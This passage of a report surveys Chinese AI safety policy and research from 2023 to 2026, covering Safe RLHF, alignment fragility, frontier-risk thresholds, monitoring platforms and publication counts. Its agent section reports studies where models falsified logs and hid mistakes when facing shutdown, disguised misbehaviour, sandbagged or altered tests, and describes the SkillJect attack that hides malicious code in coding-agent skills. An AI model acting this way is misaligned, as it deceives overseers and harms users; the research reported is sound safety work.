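Singer and colleagues give a good deal of credit to a small group of experts who had warned of catastrophic risks for years and knew how to work within the Chinese system. Xue's career supports this view. He helped produce the 2021 norms, which called for human control of AI, later signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues, and then helped build CnAISDA. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA asked for early-warning thresholds, the party's leaders held a study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the group may have influenced this.

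But the order of events doesn't prove it, because the leaders could see for themselves that AI was advancing. According to Geopolitechs, academic debates have had limited influence on policy. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group points out in DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers gave low priority to the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products depend, while Chinese models lagged behind. The decision-makers' language changed as those models approached the frontier.

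The government also had diplomatic reasons to take up safety. Singer and colleagues think it supported CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to set up talks on AI between their governments, which looked likely to end a two-year freeze. In September, a day after the new framework was released, the foreign ministry's spokesman cited it when journalists asked about American warnings of disaster. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that he also called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control".

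Other measures are meant to protect stability and security. According to the China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica, the party's own definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the regulator's tests for models. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. An analyst they quote thinks Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. If so, the proposed ban is meant partly to keep foreigners from acquiring these abilities, which is a different aim from making models safe.

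One way to judge between the two explanations is to look at what the state has funded or required. CnAISDA, the scientists' clearest success, was set up without a budget. The state's firmest demands on companies concern political content and cyber-attacks, which worried Chinese security officials long before anyone lobbied them about superintelligence. The evidence that scientists persuaded the state would be much stronger if it required companies to test models for loss of control before release and gave an independent institute the right to examine them.

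However, stability and diplomacy don't fully explain why CAICT has added deception to its benchmark, or why the new framework discusses models that deceive their evaluators. A government that wanted only obedient chatbots and a seat at summits would have little need to test for this. People who knew the research must have introduced these topics. Scientists most likely supplied many of the ideas and much of the expertise, while the government decided which ideas to adopt, and when, according to its own interests.

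### Who pays for the research

Figures for spending on safety research are scarce and hard to compare. The two state grants offered for safety topics in 2023 totalled about $140,000, and the British institute's starting budget was almost 500 times as large. This comparison makes China's spending look smaller than it is, because it sets one small grant scheme against a whole institute and leaves out what Chinese laboratories and universities spend on safety from their general budgets.

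Shanghai AI Lab shows why those budgets are hard to interpret. It receives government support, develops its own models, does commercial work and runs a large safety programme. The same engineers and computers can support more than one of these activities, so even if the laboratory's total budget were published, readers could not tell how much was spent on safety.

Companies support safety research partly with computing power. Seed said its new department would have computing and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build its most advanced models, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. It doesn't seem to have named a sum of money. Several people at WAIC told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions left Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. That is plausible, but Chinese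 companies also want the chips for other reasons, and nothing would oblige them to use the extra capacity for testing.

Philanthropic money is even harder to trace. In May 2026, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk advertised jobs at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for grantmakers with a background in China. This suggests that the funder wanted more expertise on China, but it is not evidence of grants to researchers there.

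## What Chinese safety researchers study, 2023 to 2026

Chinese safety researchers have mostly adapted methods from American and British laboratories to particular problems. Peking University's alignment group, for example, added a safety limit to RLHF and later studied how easily such training can be undone. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI test models for severe risks, often with benchmarks that foreign researchers wrote. In 2026 many groups turned to the safety of agents.

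### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People want an assistant to be both useful and safe, but these aims often conflict. For example, a model that refuses every question is safe but useless. When annotators can only pick the better answer overall, each of them has to decide how to weigh safety against usefulness, and the reward model learns a mixture of their decisions.

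In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and it counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. These categories came from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset the same group had published three months earlier. They include violence, child abuse, invasion of privacy and "controversial topics, politics", and are much closer to content safety than to loss of control.

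Dai and colleagues used these judgements to train two models. The reward model scores each answer for helpfulness. If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first about 73 per cent of the time. The cost model scores each answer for harmfulness. They trained it on the safe and unsafe labels as well as the comparisons, because comparisons alone would show which of two answers was worse but not whether either was acceptable. The labels set the boundary at zero, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below.

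Ideally, no answer would ever have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues put the limit on the average:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer, *R* is the reward, *C* is the cost, and θ stands for the language model's parameters. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over prompts and answers. The number *d* sets how strict the limit is. If *d* is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

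A standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a price for breaking the limit. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. If *J<sub>R</sub>* is the average reward and *J<sub>C</sub>* is the average cost plus *d*, the problem becomes:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\right]$$

Training alternates between the language model and the price. The language model changes so as to earn more reward at less cost, with λ as the weight on cost. Then λ changes by this rule, in which α is a small number that controls the speed:

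$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues started with λ = 1, α = 0.04 and *d* = 3. Suppose, for illustration, that the average cost is −1. This is above the target of −3, so *J<sub>C</sub>* is −1 + 3 = 2. The logarithm of λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, which makes λ about 1.083. Because the training formula divides everything by 1 + λ, the weight on reward falls from 50 to 48 per cent and the weight on cost rises from 50 to 52 per cent. If the average cost then drops to −4, *J<sub>C</sub>* becomes −1. The logarithm of λ falls to 0.08 − 0.04 × 1.083, or about 0.037, and λ falls to about 1.037, which shifts some weight back to helpfulness. Training repeats these small adjustments many times.

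A separate penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the model might start producing strange text that happens to score well with the reward and cost models.

### What the experiment found

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model built at Stanford, and ran the whole procedure three times. From the second round, team members attacked the latest model with hostile prompts and added the successful ones to the training data. A local company recruited the annotators. About 200 people applied, and 70 passed a test that required 90 per cent agreement with the researchers' answers.

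On the test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca to 2.45 per cent for Beaver-v3, the final model. Human judges also compared the two models' answers, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answers about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

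Judging helpfulness and safety separately made the annotators somewhat more consistent. They agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

Adjusting the weight on cost during training also mattered. For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with the weight fixed at one of seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still gave smaller gains than Safe RLHF.

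These are good results for the kinds of harm that the training covered. But the team wrote the test, included some of its own hostile prompts (though none used in training), and had its own annotators label the answers. Alpaca had little safety training, so it had plenty of room to improve. The experiment also covered only single questions and answers, whereas a user can lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns.

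### Who built on it

A model can meet the limit on average cost and still give some harmful answers. If nine answers have a cost of −5 and a tenth has a cost of +5, the average is −4. This meets a limit of −3, so λ falls despite the harmful tenth answer.

Researchers abroad have tried to close this loophole. Chittepu and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts, replaced the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and later put the limit on the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes both methods and proposes a third, which balances reward against cost as the language model writes each answer, without changing the model itself. This could let a company adjust the balance without paying for more training.

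Others wanted a simpler procedure, since reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power and can be unstable. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), from Tulane University in New Orleans, combines the cost limit with a method that learns more directly from preferences. A South Korean team at LG did something similar in 2025. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing penalty with a fixed one. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original update rule to models that handle images as well as text.

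Safe RLHF drew mostly on Western methods. It combined RLHF with Lagrange multipliers, which researchers in robotics and control had long used to keep learning systems within limits. Dai and colleagues claimed to be the first to combine the two, and they published their data and code, which made the method easy for others to try. Of the Chinese work described here, Safe RLHF has the clearest foreign following, but the evidence comes from research papers, which don't show whether any company uses the method in a product.

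### A broad definition of alignment

In the same month as Safe RLHF, the Peking University group and its collaborators published *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey in English. It defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and lists four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

The survey divides the work into forward alignment, which means training a system to behave well, and backward alignment, which means checking whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. Forward alignment includes learning from feedback, as in RLHF, and coping with situations that differ from the training data. Backward alignment includes tests, interpretability research and regulation. The two form a cycle. For example, if tests show that a model flatters its users, engineers can change the training and test again.

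In 2022, Kwan Yee Ng contrasted alignment with robustness and interpretability research, but the survey counts both fields as parts of alignment. This broader definition makes it easier for researchers in established Chinese laboratories to see how their own work relates to alignment. It also makes the label less informative, because papers on road signs and on deceptive models can both count as alignment research.

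### Whether alignment lasts

Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave well, is of limited use if a little more training can undo it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), also at Peking University, studied this problem in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of general text, in a stage called pre-training, and alignment training then uses far less data. Ji and colleagues argue that this difference in the amount of data makes alignment fragile.

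Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so changes in compression show how well the model still fits each set of data it has learned from. They derive that when new training disturbs a model, the damage to its fit with an older dataset is inversely proportional to the size of that dataset:

$$|D_{\text{pre}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{pre}} \;\approx\; |D_{\text{align}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{align}}$$

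The bars stand for the size of a dataset, and Δ for how much the model's fit to it worsens. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

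Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards its original state than further away from it. They trained a model in three stages on examples of good answers, saved a copy after each stage, and collected answers from all three copies. Then they trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers, and compared the training loss, which measures how badly a model fits the text it is learning.

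The experiments used three Llama models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and three datasets. Going backwards, from a later copy of a model to an earlier one, gave a lower loss than going forwards in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied widely. For the smallest Llama 2 model on one set of general instructions, the loss was 0.167 going backwards from the third copy to the first and 0.235 going forwards. In the closest case, it was 0.1719 backwards and 0.1721 forwards. The two directions also trained on different answers, so some of the difference could be only because the earlier copies wrote more predictable text.

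In another, more persuasive experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same thing happened when the team trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

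"Resist" in the paper's title describes a statistical tendency. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model knew about its training or tried to avoid it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a particular distribution of data, and that cost kept them from tracking the effect throughout a model's training. All the models were small by 2026 standards.

If the effect holds for larger models, it matters most for open-weight ones, which any user can train further. Ji and colleagues warn that better methods for reversing alignment would make it much easier to remove a model's safeguards. Their paper won a best-paper award in 2025 at the main international conference on computational linguistics. In January 2026, researchers at Zhejiang University and their partners published two papers on the same problem, covering how to preserve or repair safety in models after further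 training, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter.

### Shanghai AI Lab's warning lines

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to help developers decide when a model is too dangerous to release. The framework bases its assessment of each risk on where the model operates, the source of the threat and the abilities that make the harm possible. For instance, a model that is good at finding software flaws is more dangerous when criminals can connect it to the internet than when a security team runs it on an isolated computer.

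The framework then sets two thresholds for each risk: a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks unacceptable risk. Developers can release models below the yellow line (the green zone) normally and keep monitoring them. In the yellow zone, between the two lines, they should strengthen their safeguards and control who can use the model. Beyond the red line, they should suspend its development or deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published similar policies, which also require stricter precautions as a model's dangerous abilities grow.

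In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tested more than 20 models in seven areas: cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyber-attacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks.

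A model may be in the green zone only because the testers gave it poor tools or because it deliberately did badly. The laboratory treats deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, as a form of deception and tests for it separately.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. They tested 13 models, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones. They did not test DeepSeek's models, which is surprising given how widely people use them.

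Liu and colleagues tested models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks with exercises that involve breaking into a computer and finding a hidden piece of text. The models solved many easy and medium exercises but failed at those that required long plans. They tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their mistakes. The tests ended on 31 January 2026, so these limits may not apply to later models.

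Researchers abroad had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples could make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The most worrying Chinese result is from Liu and colleagues, who report that flawed examples making up only 1 to 5 per cent of the training data were enough to make models dishonest in other subjects. Reducing the share helped only slightly. A company that trains on large amounts of text from the internet or its users could find it difficult to keep the share below 1 per cent.

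Chinese safety researchers also studied agents that save memories and make their own tools as they work. Such an agent can learn bad habits from its own experience. For example, a customer-service agent might learn that refunds earn high ratings and begin to give refunds that nobody asked for. Written safety reminders gave only superficial protection against this. OpenClaw agents seemed to do better when they took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, since contact with other agents there did not appear to make them less safe.

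Some of the proposed remedies worked better than the reminders. With one training method, models changed their opinions up to 62 per cent less under pressure from other models, without losing general capabilities. In another, one AI system attacks software while a second repairs it, and repeated rounds led to more successful repairs. Attackers could use the same skills, but defenders need them anyway.

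Self-replication has attracted more publicity than most of these risks. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in late 2024 that ordinary open models could make working copies of themselves, but critics doubted that copying files in a prepared environment showed much about whether a model could escape from a guarded one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests the skills involved, and in late 2025 the best models were fairly good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install themselves on other machines and stay there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in practice, or that it would try without being told to.

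### Frameworks for open models and superintelligence

The rule about suspending deployment doesn't work well for open-weight models because developers can't recall them, so the important tests have to come before release. The tests should also cover versions that the testers have deliberately trained to misbehave, since Ji and colleagues' results suggest that users could train such versions with little effort.

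Concordia AI has since worked on managing the risks of open-weight models with Z.ai, which publishes the weights of many of its GLM models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai. Z.ai's involvement makes the advice more likely to be practical, but it also lets a company with a commercial interest in open release help decide what counts as safe enough.

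*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents the severe-risk tests from Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing. Many of the 21 authors, including Zeng, also belong to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. OpenAI made the word "superalignment" famous in 2023, when it set up a team by that name to study how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It disbanded the team the next year.

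### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Most tests describe a group of models at one moment, but Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeats its tests to track changes over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It looked at cyber-attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

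In each area, the platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, which reflects behavior such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. It combines the two into a Risk Index, which is high for capable models with weak safeguards. Concordia also identifies a Risk Pareto Frontier, the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe.

| Invented model | Capability | Safety | On the frontier? |
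|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | Yes, because no model is more capable |
| B | 70 | 40 | Yes, because the only more capable model is safer |
| C | 60 | 60 | No, because B is more capable and less safe |

Model A is on the frontier despite its excellent safeguards, so a model can be on the frontier without being badly protected.

In the year before the first report, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyber-attacks and 17 per cent for chemical risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. This record can never fall, and a single risky model can raise it even if most others become safer. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk, while models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then safer again in every area except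 loss of control. The index for xAI's Grok rose sharply for loss of control.

The individual tests are easier to interpret than the index. The top score on a set of hacking exercises from Stanford rose from 25 to 40 in a year. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures. Safeguards lagged behind, and only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the dangerous biology questions on one test. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about as safe.

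Concordia pays particular attention to honesty when assessing the risk of losing control of AI, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on an American honesty test, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Honesty is a reasonable early sign of how risky a model is, but an honest model could still do great damage by misunderstanding an instruction.

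Concordia uses well-known foreign tests, so its results are easy to compare with those of other evaluators. But the tests are public, and if a developer trains its model on similar questions, the model's score may improve more than its behaviour in real use.

The platform's report for the first quarter of 2026, which AI Safety in China announced on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that refusals are easier to train than honesty. An annotator can see whether a model has explained how to make a poison, and developers can penalise that answer with methods such as Safe RLHF. Whether a model has given its real reasons for an action is much harder to see, so developers can't reward honesty as reliably.

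In August 2026, soon after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with rises of 17 to 50 per cent in the first report. This doesn't necessarily mean that models had become several times more dangerous, because the new version may measure risk differently from the old one. If an index gives extra weight to crossing a threshold, a slight improvement in a model's ability can also produce a large jump.

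### Agents in 2026

Chinese researchers published many papers on AI agents in early 2026. An agent can send messages, change files and spend money, so its mistakes do more direct harm than a chatbot's bad advice. Concordia's newsletter describes several of these papers, which suggest that training a model to be helpful can itself cause problems.

Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten leading models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Some falsified logs and hid mistakes when they seemed likely to be shut down, and some bent the rules to benefit the person they were working for. Better reasoning changed the form of misbehaviour from deception to open rule-breaking with a justification, but didn't reduce the rate. The rates would be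 much lower in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish a task honestly or stop and ask.

A team around Yang Min at Fudan University worked on how to build such tests. Tests built by hand are reliable but slow to make. A language model can invent one in seconds, but the simulation may still include a file that the agent deleted three steps earlier. The team's system, AutoControl Arena, runs files, databases and tools as real code and uses a language model only for dialogue and other changeable details. Using it, the researchers found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, whereas stronger ones learned to disguise misbehaviour as legitimate work. If this holds generally, a fall in visible failures could mean that agents are getting better at hiding them.

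Shanghai AI Lab's AgentDoG monitors AI agents. Most monitoring systems only flag unsafe behaviour, but AgentDoG also identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what damage could follow. Its developers claim that it diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two much larger general models. They have released three versions, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a test set of 500 hand-checked agent interactions. The small size matters because a company would have to run the monitor constantly alongside its agents.

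Tianjin University's AIR deals with accidents that have already begun. It detects the problem, guides the agent through limiting and repairing the damage, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The researchers report success rates above 90 per cent for each step. Some incidents still go unrepaired, and some damage is permanent, such as a message sent to the wrong person.

Attackers can also exploit skills, the extra instructions and programs that people install to help coding agents. In a method called SkillJect, the attacker hides malicious code in a supporting file and adds an innocent-looking instruction that leads the agent to run it. The method worked 95 per cent of the time across four language models, compared with 11 per cent for a cruder attack. A filter that checks only the instructions would miss the attack, so the researchers recommend checking whether the instructions match what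 the code does.

Companies also have a commercial reason to study such failures. In October 2026 AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking by agents. A programming agent might, for example, alter the tests its code has to pass instead of fixing the code. Such an agent is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so its developer has reason to fix it even if nobody there worries about losing control of AI.

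## How much Chinese safety research there is, and how it is counted

By mid-2026 researchers in China were publishing 50 to 60 papers a month on frontier AI safety, up from about seven a month in 2023. Both figures come from Concordia AI's database. An American count with a broader definition suggests that China produced around ten times as many safety papers in 2024 as Concordia found.

### Concordia AI's figures

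Since 2023 Concordia has tracked both the papers and the "key groups" that write many of them.

| Date of count | Frontier safety papers a month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | – | 13 |
| May 2024 | 6 from April to October 2023, then nearly 15 | 11 |
| January 2025 | About 7 in 2023, 18 in 2024 | 24 |
| October 2025 | – | About 31 |
| July 2026 | 50 to 60 | – |

The first two rows are from Concordia AI's spring 2024 report, and the third is from its review of 2024. Brian Tse gave the October 2025 number of groups in an interview.

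The latest figure, 50 to 60 papers a month, is the least certain. Concordia released the 2026 edition of its report and an interactive website on 14 July, according to AI Safety in China, and Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution took the figure from the site. He put the 2023 figure at only a couple of papers a month and concluded that output had grown more than tenfold. Measured from Concordia's own 2023 average of seven a month, output grew seven- to ninefold. Labenz may have been thinking of the earliest months in the database, which probably had fewer papers than the year's average.

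### How a paper gets into the database

For the spring 2024 report, Concordia collected papers and preprints (papers released before peer review) to which Chinese authors had made a "substantial contribution". Each had to study a frontier model, which usually meant a large general-purpose model or an AI model for scientific research. Concordia accepted that this rule would exclude many relevant papers about smaller models because it wanted a clearly defined set of papers.

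It also left out autonomous weapons and much of the security side of *anquan*, such as protecting a model's parameters or training data from theft. It did include research on attacks that make a model misbehave, on the misuse of models for hacking or making biological and chemical weapons, and on watermarking AI-generated text and detecting deepfakes.

Under this rule, a paper on getting a chatbot to insult people would qualify, but the 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues probably would not, even if it appeared today. The 2021 paper deals directly with losing control of general AI, but it doesn't study any particular model.

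The count also depends on which papers are considered Chinese. Concordia's key groups include Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing, and a ByteDance team that did its safety research in the United States, though Concordia left that team off its map of groups. For joint papers, applying the word "substantial" means judging how much the Chinese authors contributed.

Concordia counted a group as key if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on three or more papers in the database. The authors listed last usually supervised the work.

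### Whether the figures show growth

Between the first two editions, the monthly number of papers more than doubled, but the number of key groups fell from 13 to 11 because Concordia changed how it counted them. It introduced the three-paper rule, which was much stricter than its earlier standard, and removed five groups with too few relevant papers. It also merged two groups at Tsinghua that had the same leader and added four new ones.

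The later rise from 11 to 24 is also hard to interpret. Concordia AI thought it could mean that more researchers were making frontier safety their main subject, since the monthly number of papers held steady during 2024. But the database covered about 13 months in May 2024 and more than 20 by December. If Concordia counts papers over the whole life of the database, the list will tend to grow even if the pace of research stays the same. For example, if a professor supervised one safety paper in June 2023, another that December and a third in June 2024, her group would miss the first list and appear on the second, despite her steady pace.

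The monthly paper counts are more reliable, at least up to the end of 2024, because the two editions agree. The earlier edition's rate of six papers a month from April to October 2023 makes 42, and its rate of nearly 15 a month for the next six months makes almost 90. The later edition's average of seven a month makes about 63 for April to December 2023. That leaves about 21 papers for November and December, and about 69 for January to April 2024. Those 69 papers work out to about 17 a month, close to the 18 that Concordia later reported for all of 2024. If the counting rules had changed much between the editions, the figures would probably not fit so well.

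The same check isn't possible for 2026, because the only figure available is a rounded 50 to 60. If Concordia AI counted by the same rules, output roughly tripled in two years. That would be surprising, because at the end of 2024 Concordia suggested that interest might be levelling off after the surge that followed ChatGPT. But it also expected research to pick up again if agents attracted more attention, and agents have since done so. In 2024, only 17 papers in the database had "agent" in the title.

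### One hundred papers counted three ways

Suppose people at Chinese institutions write or co-write 100 papers in a year that somebody might call *anquan* research, and three definitions are used to count them. The first requires an English title or abstract and at least one author in China. The second requires the paper to involve a large model and have a substantial Chinese contribution, roughly as Concordia does. The third also requires the paper to be about a severe risk.

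| Invented papers | Number | English, any Chinese author | Large models, substantial contribution | Severe risks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image classifiers and other small models | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks and harmful answers in large models | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Deception, loss of control or weapons misuse in large models | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Jailbreak papers written mostly abroad, with one co-author in China | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
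| Theft of training data, with no English title or abstract | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **85** | **35** | **10** |

All three totals are correct, but a headline about "Chinese AI safety papers" could use any of them.

Definitions also affect measured growth. Suppose half of the researchers who fooled image classifiers switch to fooling chatbots the next year. The first total stays at 85, and the second rises from 35 to 55, although nobody has written an extra safety paper. Something like this probably happened in China after 2022, because many laboratories already worked on robustness and large language models became the obvious thing to test. Concordia's series is good evidence that more safety research deals with large models, but it doesn't separate newcomers to safety from researchers who have changed the kind of model they study.

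### A broader count, by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, publishes a set of tables called *AI safety*. They count 6,772 articles published between 2019 and 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, or 12 per cent of the world total. The United States had 11,829, or 21 per cent. Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period and American output by 66 per cent.

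These totals cover six years, but the growth rates allow a rough estimate for each year. If output grew at a steady rate, China published about 460 articles in 2019 and about 2,130 in 2024, while the United States published about 1,500 and 2,500. China's output would have risen from less than a third of the American total to about 85 per cent of it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's count of about 2,130 articles a year is 177 a month, whereas Concordia found 18. Most of the gap must come from how they define safety, because the Observatory's count includes hundreds of Chinese articles a year from before anyone had released a model like ChatGPT. The Observatory also counts a joint paper in full for every country involved, so an article with five authors at Stanford and one at Tsinghua counts once for the United States and once for China. Its restriction to English, however, lowers China's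 count. In *The state of global AI research*, which covers all AI research, the Observatory acknowledges that Chinese institutions would have higher totals if it counted articles in Chinese.

Labenz made a more casual comparison for The Cognitive Revolution by asking chatbots how many safety papers the United States or the English-speaking countries produce. They estimated from 50 to a few hundred a month, and he concluded that the West was ahead by a multiple smaller than ten. He may be right, but he was comparing Concordia's narrow count with guesses based on no fixed definition of a safety paper. The Observatory's figures are much better for comparing the two countries because it applies the same rules to both.

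### A rising share or a rising tide

The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures suggest that China has become more important in AI safety research, and that its increase in papers does not just reflect the rapid growth of AI research of every kind. If growth was steady in each of the ten countries with the most safety articles, China produced 4.65 times as many in 2024 as in 2019, while the other nine together produced about 2.3 times as many. At their pace, China would have had about 1,050 articles in 2024, half its apparent total. Of the ten, only India grew faster, from a very low base.

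Safety has probably taken up a growing share of Chinese AI research. Only 1 per cent of the AI papers that Chinese authors published between 2017 and 2021 were about safety, compared with 5 per cent for American authors, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Chinese safety research grew more than fourfold between 2019 and 2024. China's total AI output is unlikely to have grown that fast, because the country was already publishing so much. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that the five institutions with the most AI articles between 2017 and 2022 were all Chinese.

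China produces about a third of all AI publications but only 12 per cent of the world's AI safety articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used earlier data, also found that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research overall.

### How good the papers are

In the Emerging Technology Observatory's tables, articles by American authors average 48.1 citations and those by Chinese authors 35.5. The comparison is a little unfair to China because its output grew faster, so a larger share of its articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations.

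The tables also list highly cited articles separately, and these seem to be roughly the top tenth. China has 916, or 13.5 per cent of its safety articles, and the United States has 1,643, or 13.9 per cent, so articles from the two countries are almost equally likely to be highly cited. Tsinghua has 145, the most of any institution in the world, followed by Carnegie Mellon University with 126.

Among these highly cited articles, however, the American ones average 235 citations and the Chinese ones 172. Carnegie Mellon's average is more than twice Tsinghua's. China produces plenty of influential safety research, but the most cited papers are still more often American. Joint papers blur the comparison, because a highly cited article with authors in both countries raises both averages.

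Chinese institutions have also moved up the rankings. The Emerging Technology Observatory reported in an earlier edition of its data that Tsinghua was fifth by number of safety articles and the rest of the top ten were American. Tsinghua is now second and the Chinese Academy of Sciences third. The Observatory may have revised its methods between editions, so new research may not explain the whole rise.

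Concordia tried to judge the quality of the research by the records of the people who led it. In 8 of its 11 key groups, at least one senior safety author had received or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or was among the most cited 2 per cent of scientists in their field. These records are impressive but mostly reflect other research, and the citation data stopped at the end of 2022, before the first paper in Concordia's database. A leading researcher in computer vision could still write a mediocre paper on deceptive models. Concordia called the measures incomplete and lagging, and encouraged readers to judge the papers themselves.

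Acceptance at selective conferences would be a more direct test, especially since the database includes preprints that have not passed peer review. No one seems to have published an acceptance rate for Chinese frontier safety papers. Some individual papers have been recognized, such as Ji and colleagues' award-winning paper on how easily alignment can be undone. The Center for AI Safety also included a ByteDance paper on "unlearning", which means making a model forget something it has learned, in its list of the best safety papers of 2023.

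### Content safety under another name

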